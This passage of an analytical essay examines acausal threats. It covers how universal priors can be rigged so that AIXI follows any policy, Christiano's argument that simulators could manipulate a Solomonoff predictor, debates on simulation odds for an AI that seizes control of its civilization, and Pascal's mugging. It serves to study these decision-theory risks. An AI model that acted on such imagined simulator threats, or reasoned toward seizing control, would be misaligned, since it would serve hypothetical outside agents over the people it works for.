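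With enough data, a predictor can recover from a bad starting point. According to Aaronson, the predictor can make as many serious mistakes as the right program has bits before it settles on that program, and it can never be sure that it has settled. He considers a human brain that takes 10^14 bits to describe, roughly one per synapse. Spread over an 80-year life, this is about 40,000 bits per second, so a guarantee that holds only in the long run may have little bearing on a person.

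An acausal threat is a worse case because no observation would correct the extra weight that the rigged machine gives the threatener, since it and the ordinary machine can agree on everything the engraver will ever see. Even when two priors would agree after enough evidence, that agreement does not help an updateless agent, because it chooses its policy using the prior itself.

The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller. It assigned probabilities to one machine simulating another according to the lengths of the translators, and looked for a resulting stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Another option is to require short translators to and from a reference machine, but somebody has to choose that machine. In practice, people tend to imagine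 something like Python, partly because the known laws of physics look fairly short when written in it. This is sensible, but it uses evidence about our world to choose a prior that is supposed to come before all evidence.

### A prior that can enforce any policy

Leike and Hutter showed how much damage a bad choice of machine can do. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI puts a universal prior on all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and observations, and AIXI discounts later rewards so that their total stays finite. The value of a policy at any point is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

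The theorem applies to any policy π that a computer could follow, any universal prior ξ, and any number ε greater than zero. For each choice of these, it states that there is another universal prior, ξ′, under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one, as long as AIXI has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π according to ξ is above ε. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior.

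The proof adds one environment, ν, to the original prior. While the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. As soon as the agent deviates, ν gives a reward of zero and continues to do so forever. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

It still counts as universal, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight through ξ.

An agent that follows π never observes anything that would distinguish ν from ξ, so their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). If the agent continues with π, both predict the same rewards, which are worth more than ε. If it deviates, ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most its weight times the maximum value of 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

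For example, let ε be 0.01, so ν has about 99% of the weight. Suppose π is worth 0.02, and according to the original prior a different action would certainly secure the maximum value of 1. Under the dogmatic prior, switching is worth about 0.0099, so AIXI keeps following π.

The policy can be very poor. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and AIXI can get stuck with a policy that gets every third bit right, even though guessing at random would do better. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. AIXI is safer if it cares only about the next reward. It then succeeds at predicting sequences, because later permanent losses do not matter to it.

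A bad enough prior can give an agent a reason to obey even when there is no threatener. Here, ν is a rule that connects deviation with zero reward. It has no wishes, makes no predictions and gains nothing when AIXI complies. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape the argument by rejecting premise 5, the claim that the weight of threateners does not depend on the target's response, because a policy of refusing might discourage agents from making threats but has no effect on a fixed rule. The result also doesn't require premise 1, since ν acts on AIXI directly, or large stakes, since AIXI's value is always between 0 and 1.

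When rewards have an upper limit, a threat needs substantial weight to matter, so the prior has to be very bad. Suppose that ν has a share a of the prior's weight, π is worth 0.5, and the rest of the prior implies that some other action is worth 0.6. The agent should stay with π only if a is greater than one-sixth. If a were 2^-40, ν would deter only deviations that improved the agent's prospects by less than about one part in a trillion.

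Leike and Hutter regard the machine behind the dogmatic prior as unnatural, and their theorem shows only that such machines exist. But a test of translator length might not exclude them. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits if ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to include descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and ε, but it may still be short if π is a simple policy such as always doing nothing.

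The same paper also describes a universal prior that gives AIXI no reason to obey anything, instead of making it obey an arbitrary rule. For an agent that lives for m steps, the machine that defines this prior reads m additional bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Since all scramblings have equal weight, every policy has the same expected rewards and is therefore optimal. In the net incentive, r equals k for every threat. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural too, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

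They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI never tries the forbidden action, so it never learns that the prior was wrong. Adding an incentive to explore can help, although the agent may then have to take actions that it believes will probably lose it a lot of reward. Exploring would not help the engraver, because if it refused once as an experiment, any resulting harm would happen where it could not see it.

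### Convergence and computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer the complaint about machines by appealing to convergence. Every universal prior gives some weight to every computable sequence, so any two of them will almost surely agree in the long run. A second complaint is that nobody can compute a universal prior. Finding the shortest program that produces some data requires knowing whether shorter programs that are still running will ever produce it, and no general procedure can determine that. The usual answer is to approximate, for example by searching for a fixed time and using the shortest program found.

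These two answers conflict. For any prior that a computer can calculate, a computer can also generate a sequence of bits that starts with 0 and always continues with a bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. The prior never predicts the next bit of this sequence better than a coin flip would, and it gives the complete sequence a probability of zero. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963. Two computable approximations can rule out different sequences, so evidence is not guaranteed to bring them together. They may even approach complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data. Relying on convergence therefore requires a prior that no computer can calculate, and anyone who uses an approximation gives up the guarantee.

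One reply is that the agent's true prior is the uncomputable one, and the approximations only estimate it. I find this hard to assess, because it is unclear what would make it true that a physical agent has a prior it cannot represent or act on. Another reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. This restores convergence, but it builds assumptions about the world into a prior that was supposed to do without them. People who already think a prior expresses personal assumptions can accept the dilemma without much discomfort and count the low weight of threateners among those assumptions.

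Computability also limits what a target can learn about a single threat. Finding a shorter program that describes the plate threatener raises the estimate of its weight, but searching can never lower it. A target that has searched for a year without finding a shorter program cannot infer that none exists.

### From worlds to the observers in them

The basic universal prior assigns weight to sequences of data or whole worlds, and one world may contain many threateners. This causes a problem for the bit accounting. A fairly short program can run every other program by doing one step of the first, then one step each of the first two, and so on. It eventually produces every threatener that any program could describe. If each threatener had the full weight of this short program, adding details to a demand would not reduce its weight, and specifying six digits would no longer make the threat a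 million times weaker.

Giving less weight to observers who take more information to locate avoids this. The best-known way to do so is UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), which Wei Dai originated on a mailing list in the late 1990s. It applies the universal prior to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience. The shortest program for an experience is supposed to be a description of a universe followed by directions for finding the observer in it. If the description has length u and the directions have length x, the observer-moment's weight is about 2^-(u + x).

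In simple cases, this weighting agrees with common sense. Two copies of a person in similar surroundings have directions of similar length, so they get about the same weight. The total weight also stays finite in an infinite universe. If an experience happens 10^30 steps after some natural starting time, its directions need about 100 bits just to give the time. Most observers in an infinite universe need far longer directions than that, so each gets much less weight.

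For the engraver, the directions that matter are those that locate whoever suffers the harm, so damage to a region that is hard to locate counts for little. If the victim is a copy of the engraver, the directions have to locate the simulator's computer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that simulators could gain considerable influence over the universal prior.

The proposal's supporters mostly find it plausible that the shortest program splits into a universe and a set of directions, but they have not proved it. Even if it does split, nobody knows what the shortest directions look like. They might work by counting positions in space and time, listing computers, or starting from a conspicuous landmark, and each method would favour different observers. The choice of machine also affects all of this.

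The results can also be strange. Suppose identical people are in identical numbered rooms, and the shortest directions give the room number in binary. Room 1 takes one bit and room 10 takes four (1010), so the person in room 1 has eight times the weight of the person in room 10. For rooms 1 and 2 alone, the weights are two to one. Each person, not knowing which of these two rooms they are in, is offered a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $50 in room 2. By these weights the bet is worth about $3.33, so both accept, and together they are certain to lose $20.

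A similar problem arises with simulated people. If a computer is two atoms thick, directions for locating a person simulated on it could point to either layer, so that person may count twice as much as one simulated on a computer one atom thick. Moving someone to the thinner computer would then be as bad as taking a 50% chance of ending the simulation, even though the person would not notice the move. Dai himself later rejected UDASSA.

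As a supporter could reply, room numbers are a toy example and the true directions are probably different. But the target doesn't know the true directions, so it can't say what any observer's weight is. It would have to guess which directions are shortest, and a threatener's weight could change by many orders of magnitude depending on the guess.

The natural alternative is to count all observers equally. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, one reasons as though one were a random observer from some reference class. Tomasik objects in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that the choice of class is arbitrary and does not correspond to anything physical. He also considers a method from the statistician Radford Neal that needs no reference class. It works well in small finite cases but has problems when the multiverse is large enough.

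Equal counting gives no answer in an infinite universe. If each of infinitely many observers gets the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. Proportions do not help either, because they depend on the order in which observers are counted. Suppose that infinitely many observers live near a threatener and infinitely many do not. If the two groups are listed alternately, half of the observers on the list live near a threatener. If each observer who does is followed by two who do not, the proportion is one-third, although the observers are the same. One could instead count within a growing region of space, but the proportion may depend on the region's shape and may never converge. Tomasik thinks that indifference between observers who cannot tell themselves apart may still support some conclusions in infinite cases. That indifference does not supply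 the weights needed to calculate the net incentive. Weights over infinitely many observers can add up to one only if some observers get more weight than others, and UDASSA is one way of choosing which.

### How far the low weight is a choice

Part of the claim that threateners have near-zero measure is true on any prior, whether or not it favors simplicity as Solomonoff's does. The weights of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to at most one, so at most a thousand of them can have a weight of a thousandth or more. There are infinitely many detailed hypotheses about who might be making which demand, so all but a finite number must fall below any positive threshold, however low. Adding more detail to a threat never raises its weight.

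A prior's weights must eventually decline as programs get longer, but this does not determine which hypotheses are exceptions. A prior could give more and more weight to longer programs up to a length of a billion bits before the decline began. When ε is small, the dogmatic prior gives nearly all its weight to a single rule that punishes disobedience. So whether a particular demand has negligible weight depends on the choice of machine and, in a world with many observers, also on the choice of directions. Treating the weights as degrees of concern does not remove this dependence, although it may make it easier to accept, because people expect to choose what they care about.

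I think the choice is still defensible in ordinary cases. People rely on the same judgement when they call a rigged machine unnatural and when they expect the sun to rise tomorrow, since a machine could equally well give its shortest programs to worlds in which the sun does not rise. A target that abandoned this judgement because of threateners would have no basis for its other predictions. But under this judgement the weight of threateners is low, not zero, and in the running example a weight of 2^-40 was enough to make the engraver obey.

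## How much weight goes to agents who simulate the target

Before the target looked at any evidence, it gave the plate threatener a weight of 2^-40, because describing the threatener's world, location and demand took 40 bits. Once the target takes its evidence into account, it compares only the programs that reproduce everything it has observed, and all of those are long. A program that contains simulators can then get a large share of the weight by being slightly shorter than the others. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that such programs probably make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it to make an important decision. People who accept the argument call the prior "malign".

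### A detour through another universe

Suppose the target has a camera and uses the universal prior to predict the next bits it will record. The obvious program describes the laws and starting conditions of the target's universe, locates the camera within it, and adds a rule for turning what happens there into bits. The laws may be short, but locating the camera takes a long description because nothing in fundamental physics distinguishes it from countless other things.

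The shortest program may therefore produce its output indirectly. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates this with a version of Python in which every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in this version is to write that command once, with each letter repeated ten times, and put an ordinary Python program in the quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program for the camera's bits might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants compute them.

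Simple universes can contain agents. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. One program for these rules takes only 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern, enough to set each cell in an 8-by-8 square, and 2 bytes for a rule about which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu thinks anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable. The 8 bytes for the pattern are the weakest part of this estimate, because they rely on a guess that some arrangement of 64 cells would eventually give rise to intelligent life.

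Given enough time, agents in such a universe may spread through it and learn its laws. If the laws are simple, they can conclude that short programs run their universe and read bits from it, and work out which places those programs are most likely to read. By controlling those places, they control the output. They have a motive to do so if people in other universes act on predictions from the universal prior. They could reproduce one such person's observations up to the moment of an important choice, and then continue with whatever bits would lead the person to make the choice the agents prefer.

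The simulators still have to decide whose observations to reproduce. If they spread their efforts equally over a million targets, each target gets a millionth of the program's weight, as if the program were 20 bits longer. But they can simulate only the targets they would gain from influencing. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases saves the simulators about 30 to 40 bits. The base-world program makes no such saving unless it defines an important decision.

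With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Part of the program | Base world (bits) | Simulators (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 | 300 |
| Where to read the output | 200 | 30 |
| Whose observations the simulators reproduce | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 500 | 480 |

The simulators' program is 20 bits shorter, so the target should consider it about a million times more likely. But nobody can measure these numbers, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If choosing the target took 190 bits instead of 150, the odds would be about a million to one the other way.

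Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for a long time and then starts to deceive need not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly, because it doesn't have to contain the deception. It contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants come up with the plan. For the same reason, a threatener in such a universe doesn't need the 8 bits used to specify the plate threatener's demand, although somebody in the simulators' world must still make that demand.

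### From a prediction to a threat

So far, the simulators have only supplied predictions. To make a threat, they let the continuation depend on what the target does. The copy of the target goes on observing a normal world if it performs A, and suffers a large loss if it refuses. If programs like this have enough weight, the target expects a loss if it refuses.

A threat from agents who simulate the target is the only kind of acausal threat that also works on a causal decision theorist. It requires much less threatened harm than the other kinds. If simulators who demand engraved plates have 1% of the target's credence after it has considered its evidence, a threatened harm of 1,000 gives a net incentive of 10, ten times what the target loses by complying. With a weight of 2^-40, the harm would have to exceed a trillion to outweigh that loss.

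Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a scenario in which a civilization in one universe, Adversaria, simulates decision makers in another, Predictoria, and interferes with the simulations just after important decisions. The people of Predictoria worry that they may be in one of the simulations, so they try to guess which actions the simulators would punish.

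An agent that really used the universal prior would not have to guess what the simulators want, because the prior includes the output of every program and the punishment would appear among the agent's predictions. A physical target has to infer the demand by reasoning about the simulators, which may be impossible. Charlie Steiner, who wrote about Christiano's argument in 2022, pointed out that creatures in a simple universe need not have simple desires, since our own universe may be simple and our desires are not. If a target cannot tell which action the simulators want, it has no reason to let r and k differ, so its net incentive is zero however likely it is to be in a simulation.

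If the target can identify the demand, experience may do little to weaken the threat. As someone noted in the discussion under Wyeth's essay, a target that obeys for a promised reward soon finds out whether the reward arrives, while one that obeys a threat never finds out what would have happened if it had refused.

A commenter on Xu's essay found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, because one should always have some doubt about whether this is the right way to reason. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to take drastic action because of such an argument. But a 95% cap on confidence would not have stopped the engraver in the example, who obeyed at 1%.

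### Can the simulators find the output?

The AI researcher Michael Cohen thought that the simulators would not know how to influence the prediction. He described the universal prior in terms of a Turing machine that reads random bits from one tape, does its calculations on work tapes, and writes its output on a tape it can never read. Agents who arise in the calculations exist on the work tapes. Nothing there depends on the output, so they cannot discover how the machine turns events in their world into bits. For every machine that writes 1 in a given situation, an equally likely machine runs the same world and writes 0.

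His example was a machine with two work tapes, one input tape, a binary alphabet and ten internal states. It can be in 80 situations, and in each it may write 0, 1 or nothing. The inhabitants would have to guess which of 3^80 output rules applies to them, and a correct guess is worth about 127 bits.

Christiano agreed that the simulators would control the output under only a tiny fraction of the possible rules. But only a tiny fraction of rules record what a particular camera sees, either, and nobody built the camera with the machine in mind. The simulators would study the likely rules for an extremely long time and build whatever structures those rules were most likely to pick up, so he was confident that their fraction would be far larger. The same reply applies to the worry that the simulators may be unable to reach the easiest places to read from, for instance because reading starts before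 life appears. The base-world program must specify a starting time too. A program can also wait for a signal that would rarely occur by chance, which gives the simulators as long as they need.

Cohen's second objection was about the inhabitants' motive. Their world affects the prediction only while its output matches somebody's observations. If they want to keep that influence, their best policy is to change nothing, since they don't know which changes would spoil the match. Trying to deceive at just the right moment risks losing their influence in return for an effect they cannot predict.

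Christiano answered that a civilization could limit what it gave up by making the attempt with a probability of 1%, which lowers the weight of the outcome by less than 7 bits. Cohen thought that this replaced the agents' reasoning with chance. If one option is certain to yield 0.9 and another yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, a sensible agent does not toss a coin and then act as though it knew what the second option would yield. He suspected that the argument relied on small concessions of this kind at every step, and that together they left the agents' goals explaining very little of what they did.

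Christiano is more convincing on output rules, because the comparison is relative and the camera has the same problem. Cohen's point about motive is harder to answer, especially for threats, because a simulator must use resources to reproduce a target's life and then make the simulation stop matching that life by carrying out a punishment, without learning whether any target outside the simulation obeyed.

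### Steiner's estimate

Steiner expected the argument to fail, because complicated worlds like the target's far outnumber the simple worlds whose inhabitants might try to influence them, but a rough calculation changed his mind. A person who lives for 80 years and receives 10^7 bits of sensory data per second has about 10^16 bits to explain. Describing the Earth directly would take too many bits, because it contains around 10^51 electrons. Describing the whole universe takes far fewer, perhaps a few hundred. The program must then describe the kind of observer and pick out the right one from everything similar in the universe. Steiner estimated that describing a simple computer takes a few thousand bits and describing a human takes about 10^8 bits of functional DNA.

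He thought the simulators' universe would be about as complex as ours, and reading data from it only slightly easier. The difference is in how each side picks out the observer. The base-world program has to distinguish the target from every similar being in the universe, while the simulators only have to distinguish it from others who use the universal prior. If only one being in the universe ever uses the prior, the simulators need little more than a description of the universe, and they easily get more weight. If every similar being uses it, both sides need an equally long description to pick one out, and the simulators get less weight because the rest of their description is longer. They regain the advantage if the target is easy to describe in some other way, such as being the first person to use the prior for a crucial decision.

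Steiner was about 85% confident in his analysis, but it supports much weaker conclusions about threats to ordinary agents than the word "malign" suggests. The argument gives threateners a large weight mainly when the target is unusual and its choice matters to many others. An engraver with a metal plate is one of a vast number of similar agents making similarly minor choices, so simulators would need almost as many bits to find the engraver as the base-world program does. Xu considers whether some agents might enjoy making accurate predictions for their own sake, and so would reproduce the observations behind unimportant decisions too. Such simulators would be in the engraver's prior, but they would have no particular reason to threaten the engraver.

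Nobody has a machine that computes the universal prior, so Steiner regarded the result as a curiosity. He did not expect practical approximations to have the same problem, because they either ignore hypotheses they cannot simulate or would have great difficulty working out what the simulators want.

### Predicting someone who uses an uncomputable prior

The simulators do not have such a machine either. In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that this makes their plan incoherent. The plan requires them to search for universes in which people use the universal prior. If those people use the real one, the simulators cannot simulate them, because the simulators live inside a computer program and no computer can do it. If those people use an approximation that a computer can run, they will probably choose one that favours fast programs, because a program that runs an entire universe takes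 too long. The simulators' own program runs an entire universe, so it would have little weight in the approximation.

The simulators also face a problem of self-reference. The programs that the simulated people consult include the one that contains the simulators. To find out what it will tell those people, the simulators would have to simulate themselves, and the simulation would always lag behind their world because it is only one part of it. By the time the simulation reached the moment they wanted to influence, that moment would be far in their past.

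Defenders reply that the simulators can reason about the prior without running it. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess whom the government will trust without simulating the government and the other nine experts. Chess programs reason about an opponent who is reasoning about them, and can play quite well even if they treat the deepest moves as random. Nostalgebraist accepted that such shortcuts often work, but said that someone has to check that they do. In some physical problems, an arbitrarily small effect still changes the overall result. For example, a calculation that leaves out the thin layer of air around a wing gets the wing's behaviour badly wrong.

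Christiano had earlier worked on reflective oracles, a formal tool that might help. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where necessary to avoid contradictions. One commenter suspected that a message sent through such an oracle would be pure noise, like the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. Another replied that the noise depends on the game. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with everyone's predictions, knowing that the action is one of those two already conveys 99 bits.

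Steiner suggested another way around the problem, in which the simulators run a universe up to the first moment when somebody is about to consult the prior and prepare their message for that moment. This requires no uncomputable steps. For later moments, they would have to guess the prior's earlier answers, with a penalty of one bit for each bit of the answer. Every competing program would incur the same penalty, because none of them can predict the answers.

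Steiner's suggestion answers the strongest version of the objection for a target that really has the uncomputable prior. It does not help with targets that use fast approximations, which are the only kind that could exist in a universe like ours.

### Limits on computation

The universal prior does not penalise a program for running slowly, but simulators could use their computers for other things. Reproducing a target accurately may require an exact simulation of its history. According to Xu, the amount of computation required is roughly fixed and the results may be useful in many universes, so a civilization with enough computing power could find the simulation worthwhile. Not every civilization has to reach that conclusion, because the argument requires only one simple universe whose inhabitants care about the target's decision.

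A target could change its prior instead. The *speed prior* adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time, so a program that runs for 2^300 steps is penalized an extra 300 bits. This lowers the weight of programs that run another universe until life evolves there and simulates ours. However, a program that runs our own universe from the beginning gets a similar penalty. A speed prior would favour shortcuts over both, and some shortcuts may involve simulators. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) suggests a compact and efficient program that reasons abstractly about how likely the target is to be in one of the simulators' simulations, without ever representing their universe in full. A commenter doubted this would work, because the program would still have to simulate the simulators to find out what they wanted the target to see.

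Xu also considers using precise historical data to choose the machine that defines the prior. Simulators could not tell which machine a target was using without reproducing its history in detail, so none of them would have a large advantage over the others. That would make threats less likely to be worthwhile, provided that detailed histories are hard to reproduce for every civilization that might want to threaten the target.

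### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth originally saw no problem for the universal prior. He reasoned that if the prior gave significant weight to the possibility that the target was in a simulation, the target should do so too, and there was no attack to defend against. He partly changed his mind in 2025, after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, because he came to think that the prior is wrong in a way that simulators can exploit.

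The prior fails to account for the fact that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It treats its observations as data that could have come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A base-world program therefore needs some bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of something that thinks. Simulators want to influence decision makers, so their program can specify most of this without extra bits. A review of Xu's essay similarly argues that being in a simulation explains the laws of physics no better, but does explain why the observations are those of somebody with an important choice to make.

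Wyeth thought the dispute depends on whether the laws of Adversaria take more bits to describe than the directions to the target in Predictoria. He was not sure of the answer, but he thought the simulators could not outweigh the base-world program by much. Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life that spreads everywhere, so a description of those laws also provides a fairly short description of intelligence. The base-world program could use that description to find the target.

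Wyeth still had many reservations. Adversaria must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes many bits. Its inhabitants need plenty of computing power and must care a great deal about influencing universes they will never see, which he thinks may be a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The people of Predictoria must be able to reason about Adversaria well enough for the threat to reach them.

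The simulators' weight should also shrink over time. Wyeth assumed that the moments they interfere with have short descriptions, because specifying a complicated moment would take too many bits. There are only about two million descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so at most about two million of the first trillion moments in a target's life can be that easy to specify, or one in 500,000. As such moments become rarer and pass without interference, the target should grow more confident that it is in the base world. The effect is slow, and Wyeth thought that fear of Adversaria might influence Predictoria for many years. His best guess was that the prior is not malign in practice.

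### Targets that know they are part of a world

If the prior goes wrong because it doesn't account for the fact that it runs on a computer, one remedy is an inductor that does. *Some problems with making induction benign* argues that such an inductor would face a different problem. Suppose a distant civilization builds a huge number of these inductors and feeds them the observations a real one is likely to have. Most inductors with those observations then belong to the civilization, and a target that counts them will predict whatever observations the civilization has chosen to show them.

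Finding a physical difference between real and simulated observers would not help much, because the civilization could use real planets. It could turn some of its galaxies into what the 2017 essay calls zoos, where life resembles ours and hidden machines interfere when someone makes an important choice. One could give more weight to observers whose decisions affect more of the universe, but then the civilization could try to make its zoos seem important.

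The argument no longer depends on the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024) holds in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff's method. The main question is then how to compare the number of simulated targets with the number of real ones.

### A trillion copies

Wei Dai, responding to an earlier essay by Wyeth, considered a civilization, Adversaria, that runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each a physical reconstruction with hidden devices that can alter events. He assumed that both universes have the same laws. A program that describes the real Predictoria contains those laws, the starting conditions of its universe and directions to the planet. A program that describes one of the simulations contains the same laws, the starting conditions of Adversaria's universe and directions to that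 simulation. The two programs should be about the same length, so each simulation has about as much weight as the original, and a trillion of them have about a trillion times as much.

Dai noted that this requires civilizations like Predictoria to develop fairly often into ones like Adversaria. He also thought the target's experience might not lower the simulators' share. They could stop each simulation some time after interfering with it and start a new one from an untouched copy of Predictoria, so there would always be many simulations in which nothing strange had happened yet.

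The factor of a trillion depends on the addresses used to locate the copies. Each copy needs its own address, and the weights of addresses, like those of programs, add up to at most one. So all the copies in a universe together cannot have more weight than the universe itself, however many there are.

If each copy sits in an arbitrary place with a 200-bit address, a trillion copies together have a trillion times the weight of one, and Dai's conclusion holds. But suppose the simulators number their copies from some obvious starting point, and copy number n has a share of 1/(n × (n + 1)) of their universe's weight. The first copy then has one half, the second a sixth, and the third a twelfth. A trillion copies together have just under the whole weight, so going from one copy to a trillion only about doubles their combined weight.

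Christiano supposes that a simulator that understands the universal prior would use the shortest address it could control. Its first copy would already have much of the available weight, and more copies would add little. Extra copies help most when the simulator cannot reach any short address, but each copy then starts with very little weight. Wyeth also denied in the discussion that running a trillion simulations gives a civilization a trillion times the weight of running one.

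A rule that counts observers equally doesn't discount copies for the addresses needed to locate them, so the trillion copies count in full. This gives threateners much more weight, but the rule works only in finite worlds.

### Soares and Matolcsi on the odds of being simulated

Even without addresses, simulators may have trouble producing the right copies. Soares and Matolcsi argued about this in 2024 while discussing Matolcsi's plan to reward simulated AIs that spare people. The plan, like a threat from simulators, works only if the target thinks it might be in a simulation.

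Soares thought that the target should be almost certain that it is in the base world. If that hypothesis has probability p, then being in one particular simulation has a probability of about p × 2^-N, where N measures how badly the simulators' guesses about targets match reality. With M simulations, the odds of being in one are

M × 2^-N

If N is 75 and the simulators run 10^12 simulations, the odds are about 2.6 × 10^-11, or one in 38 billion. The odds would be even if the simulators ran about 3.8 × 10^22 simulations.

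He compared the simulators to someone trying to reproduce a chamber of gas that was once squeezed into a corner and has long since spread out. They can easily invent an arrangement of particles that looks right today, but almost none of the invented arrangements would return to the corner if every particle's motion were reversed, as the real one would. Starting the simulation ten minutes earlier hardly helps, because the simulators still have to invent the arrangement at that time. To match physics, they would have to start at the beginning, which for a civilization means the big bang.

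Matolcsi replied that the target, like the simulators, doesn't know which planets and civilizations physics tends to produce, so each odd detail it observes is as surprising if it is in the base world as if it is in a simulation. The factor of 2^-N then applies to both hypotheses and cancels.

In Matolcsi's example, half of all civilizations keep control of their AI systems, and each of those runs two simulations of an AI that seizes control. Out of 100 civilizations, 50 lose control, which gives 50 real AIs that have seized it, and the other 50 run 100 simulations. An AI that knows only that it has seized control of a young civilization is therefore in a simulation with probability 100/150, or 2/3. The AI might then notice that its planet's gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared and that the species that built it has two eyes. Matolcsi thought it should keep its estimate at 2/3, because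 it cannot tell whether such facts are more common in reality or in simulations.

Both calculations fit into one formula. The odds of being in a simulation are 2 to 1 before the details, multiplied by

(chance of the details in a simulation) / (chance of the details in the base world)

Matolcsi sets this ratio to 1. If the simulators' guesses give the details half the probability that physics gives them, the odds of being in a simulation fall to even. The chance is about 0.2% if the gap is 10 bits, and negligible if it is 75 bits.

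Soares first described N as the entropy of the distribution the simulators sample from, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which possible target they picked. If N measures only that, Matolcsi is right that it cancels, because physics also spreads probability over many possible targets. The extra spread caused by the simulators' bad guesses does not cancel, and Soares's gas example is about this extra spread.

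The two therefore disagree about which probabilities the target may use for the base world. Soares lets it use the ones that physics implies, even though it cannot calculate them, while Matolcsi allows only those it can work out for itself. Soares argued that everyone already reasons his way. People cannot run the universe backwards to check that their past is orderly and goes back to the big bang, but they believe it because no other hypothesis explains their observations nearly as simply. He admitted that the step felt like a clever trick, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason. Each offered to bet $100 that independent judges would agree with him.

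Another participant defended Soares's position using Solomonoff's method, arguing that a program that puts the target in a simulation must describe the universe and then locate the simulation inside it, so it should be longer than one that puts the target in the base world. Matolcsi answered that the base-world program also has to locate a planet, a time and a place, and that neither set of directions is obviously longer. The simulators could even wait for life to evolve on a distant planet and watch what happened there. Soares conceded that the directions would be comparable if the simulators could run only one simulation, but objected that there are 2^N possible simulations and somebody has to choose among them.

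Soares seems to be right about an ideal target with the universal prior. Its weights depend on what the programs actually output, so careless simulators lose weight whether or not anyone can detect their mistakes. A target with limited computing power cannot use a difference it cannot estimate, and it will find Matolcsi's reasoning hard to avoid unless it takes Soares's assumption on trust. But if a civilization could run the laws of physics from the big bang, it would sample from nearly the right distribution, and N would be close to zero for either kind of target.

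Neither answer protects the engraver in the running example. Suppose that every simulation belongs to a threatener that demands a plate and threatens a harm of 10^13. With Soares's odds of 2.6 × 10^-11, the net incentive is about 260, while the plate is worth only one unit. Refusing would be the better choice only if N were at least 84, instead of 75, and each tenfold increase in the threatened harm offsets a little over three bits of N.

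## Whether very large threatened harms outweigh tiny probabilities

The engraver obeys in these examples because a tiny weight multiplied by an enormous harm exceeds the cost of a plate. Premise 3 relies on that multiplication, and on a larger harm always being available when the product is too small. Few people object to multiplying when they insure a house, but many more object when the probability is one in a trillion. The best-known dispute about such cases concerns Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger has no weapon.

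### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and claims that our world is a simulation. If he isn't paid, he says, he will use powers from outside it to harm 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. So 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by any probability that a person could write down leaves it practically unchanged.

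The name "Pascal's mugging" refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The mugger threatens a finite harm, so his victim cannot use doubts about reasoning with infinities to dismiss the threat.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. His Pascal values every additional happy day equally and carries ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers, and Pascal admits a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has them and would keep any promise he made. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days and he would lose the equivalent of one, so he hands over his wallet.

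In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal names a single probability for every promise the mugger might make, before he hears the promise. Earlier he was more careful, and thought a repayment of 20,000 livres much less likely than one of 100. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger did not object to that reasoning. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* still gives a reason to take the offer seriously. An agent committed to ignoring blackmail and accepting only mutually beneficial trades can dismiss Yudkowsky's mugger, but the same paper finds that this commitment does not rule out Bostrom's version.

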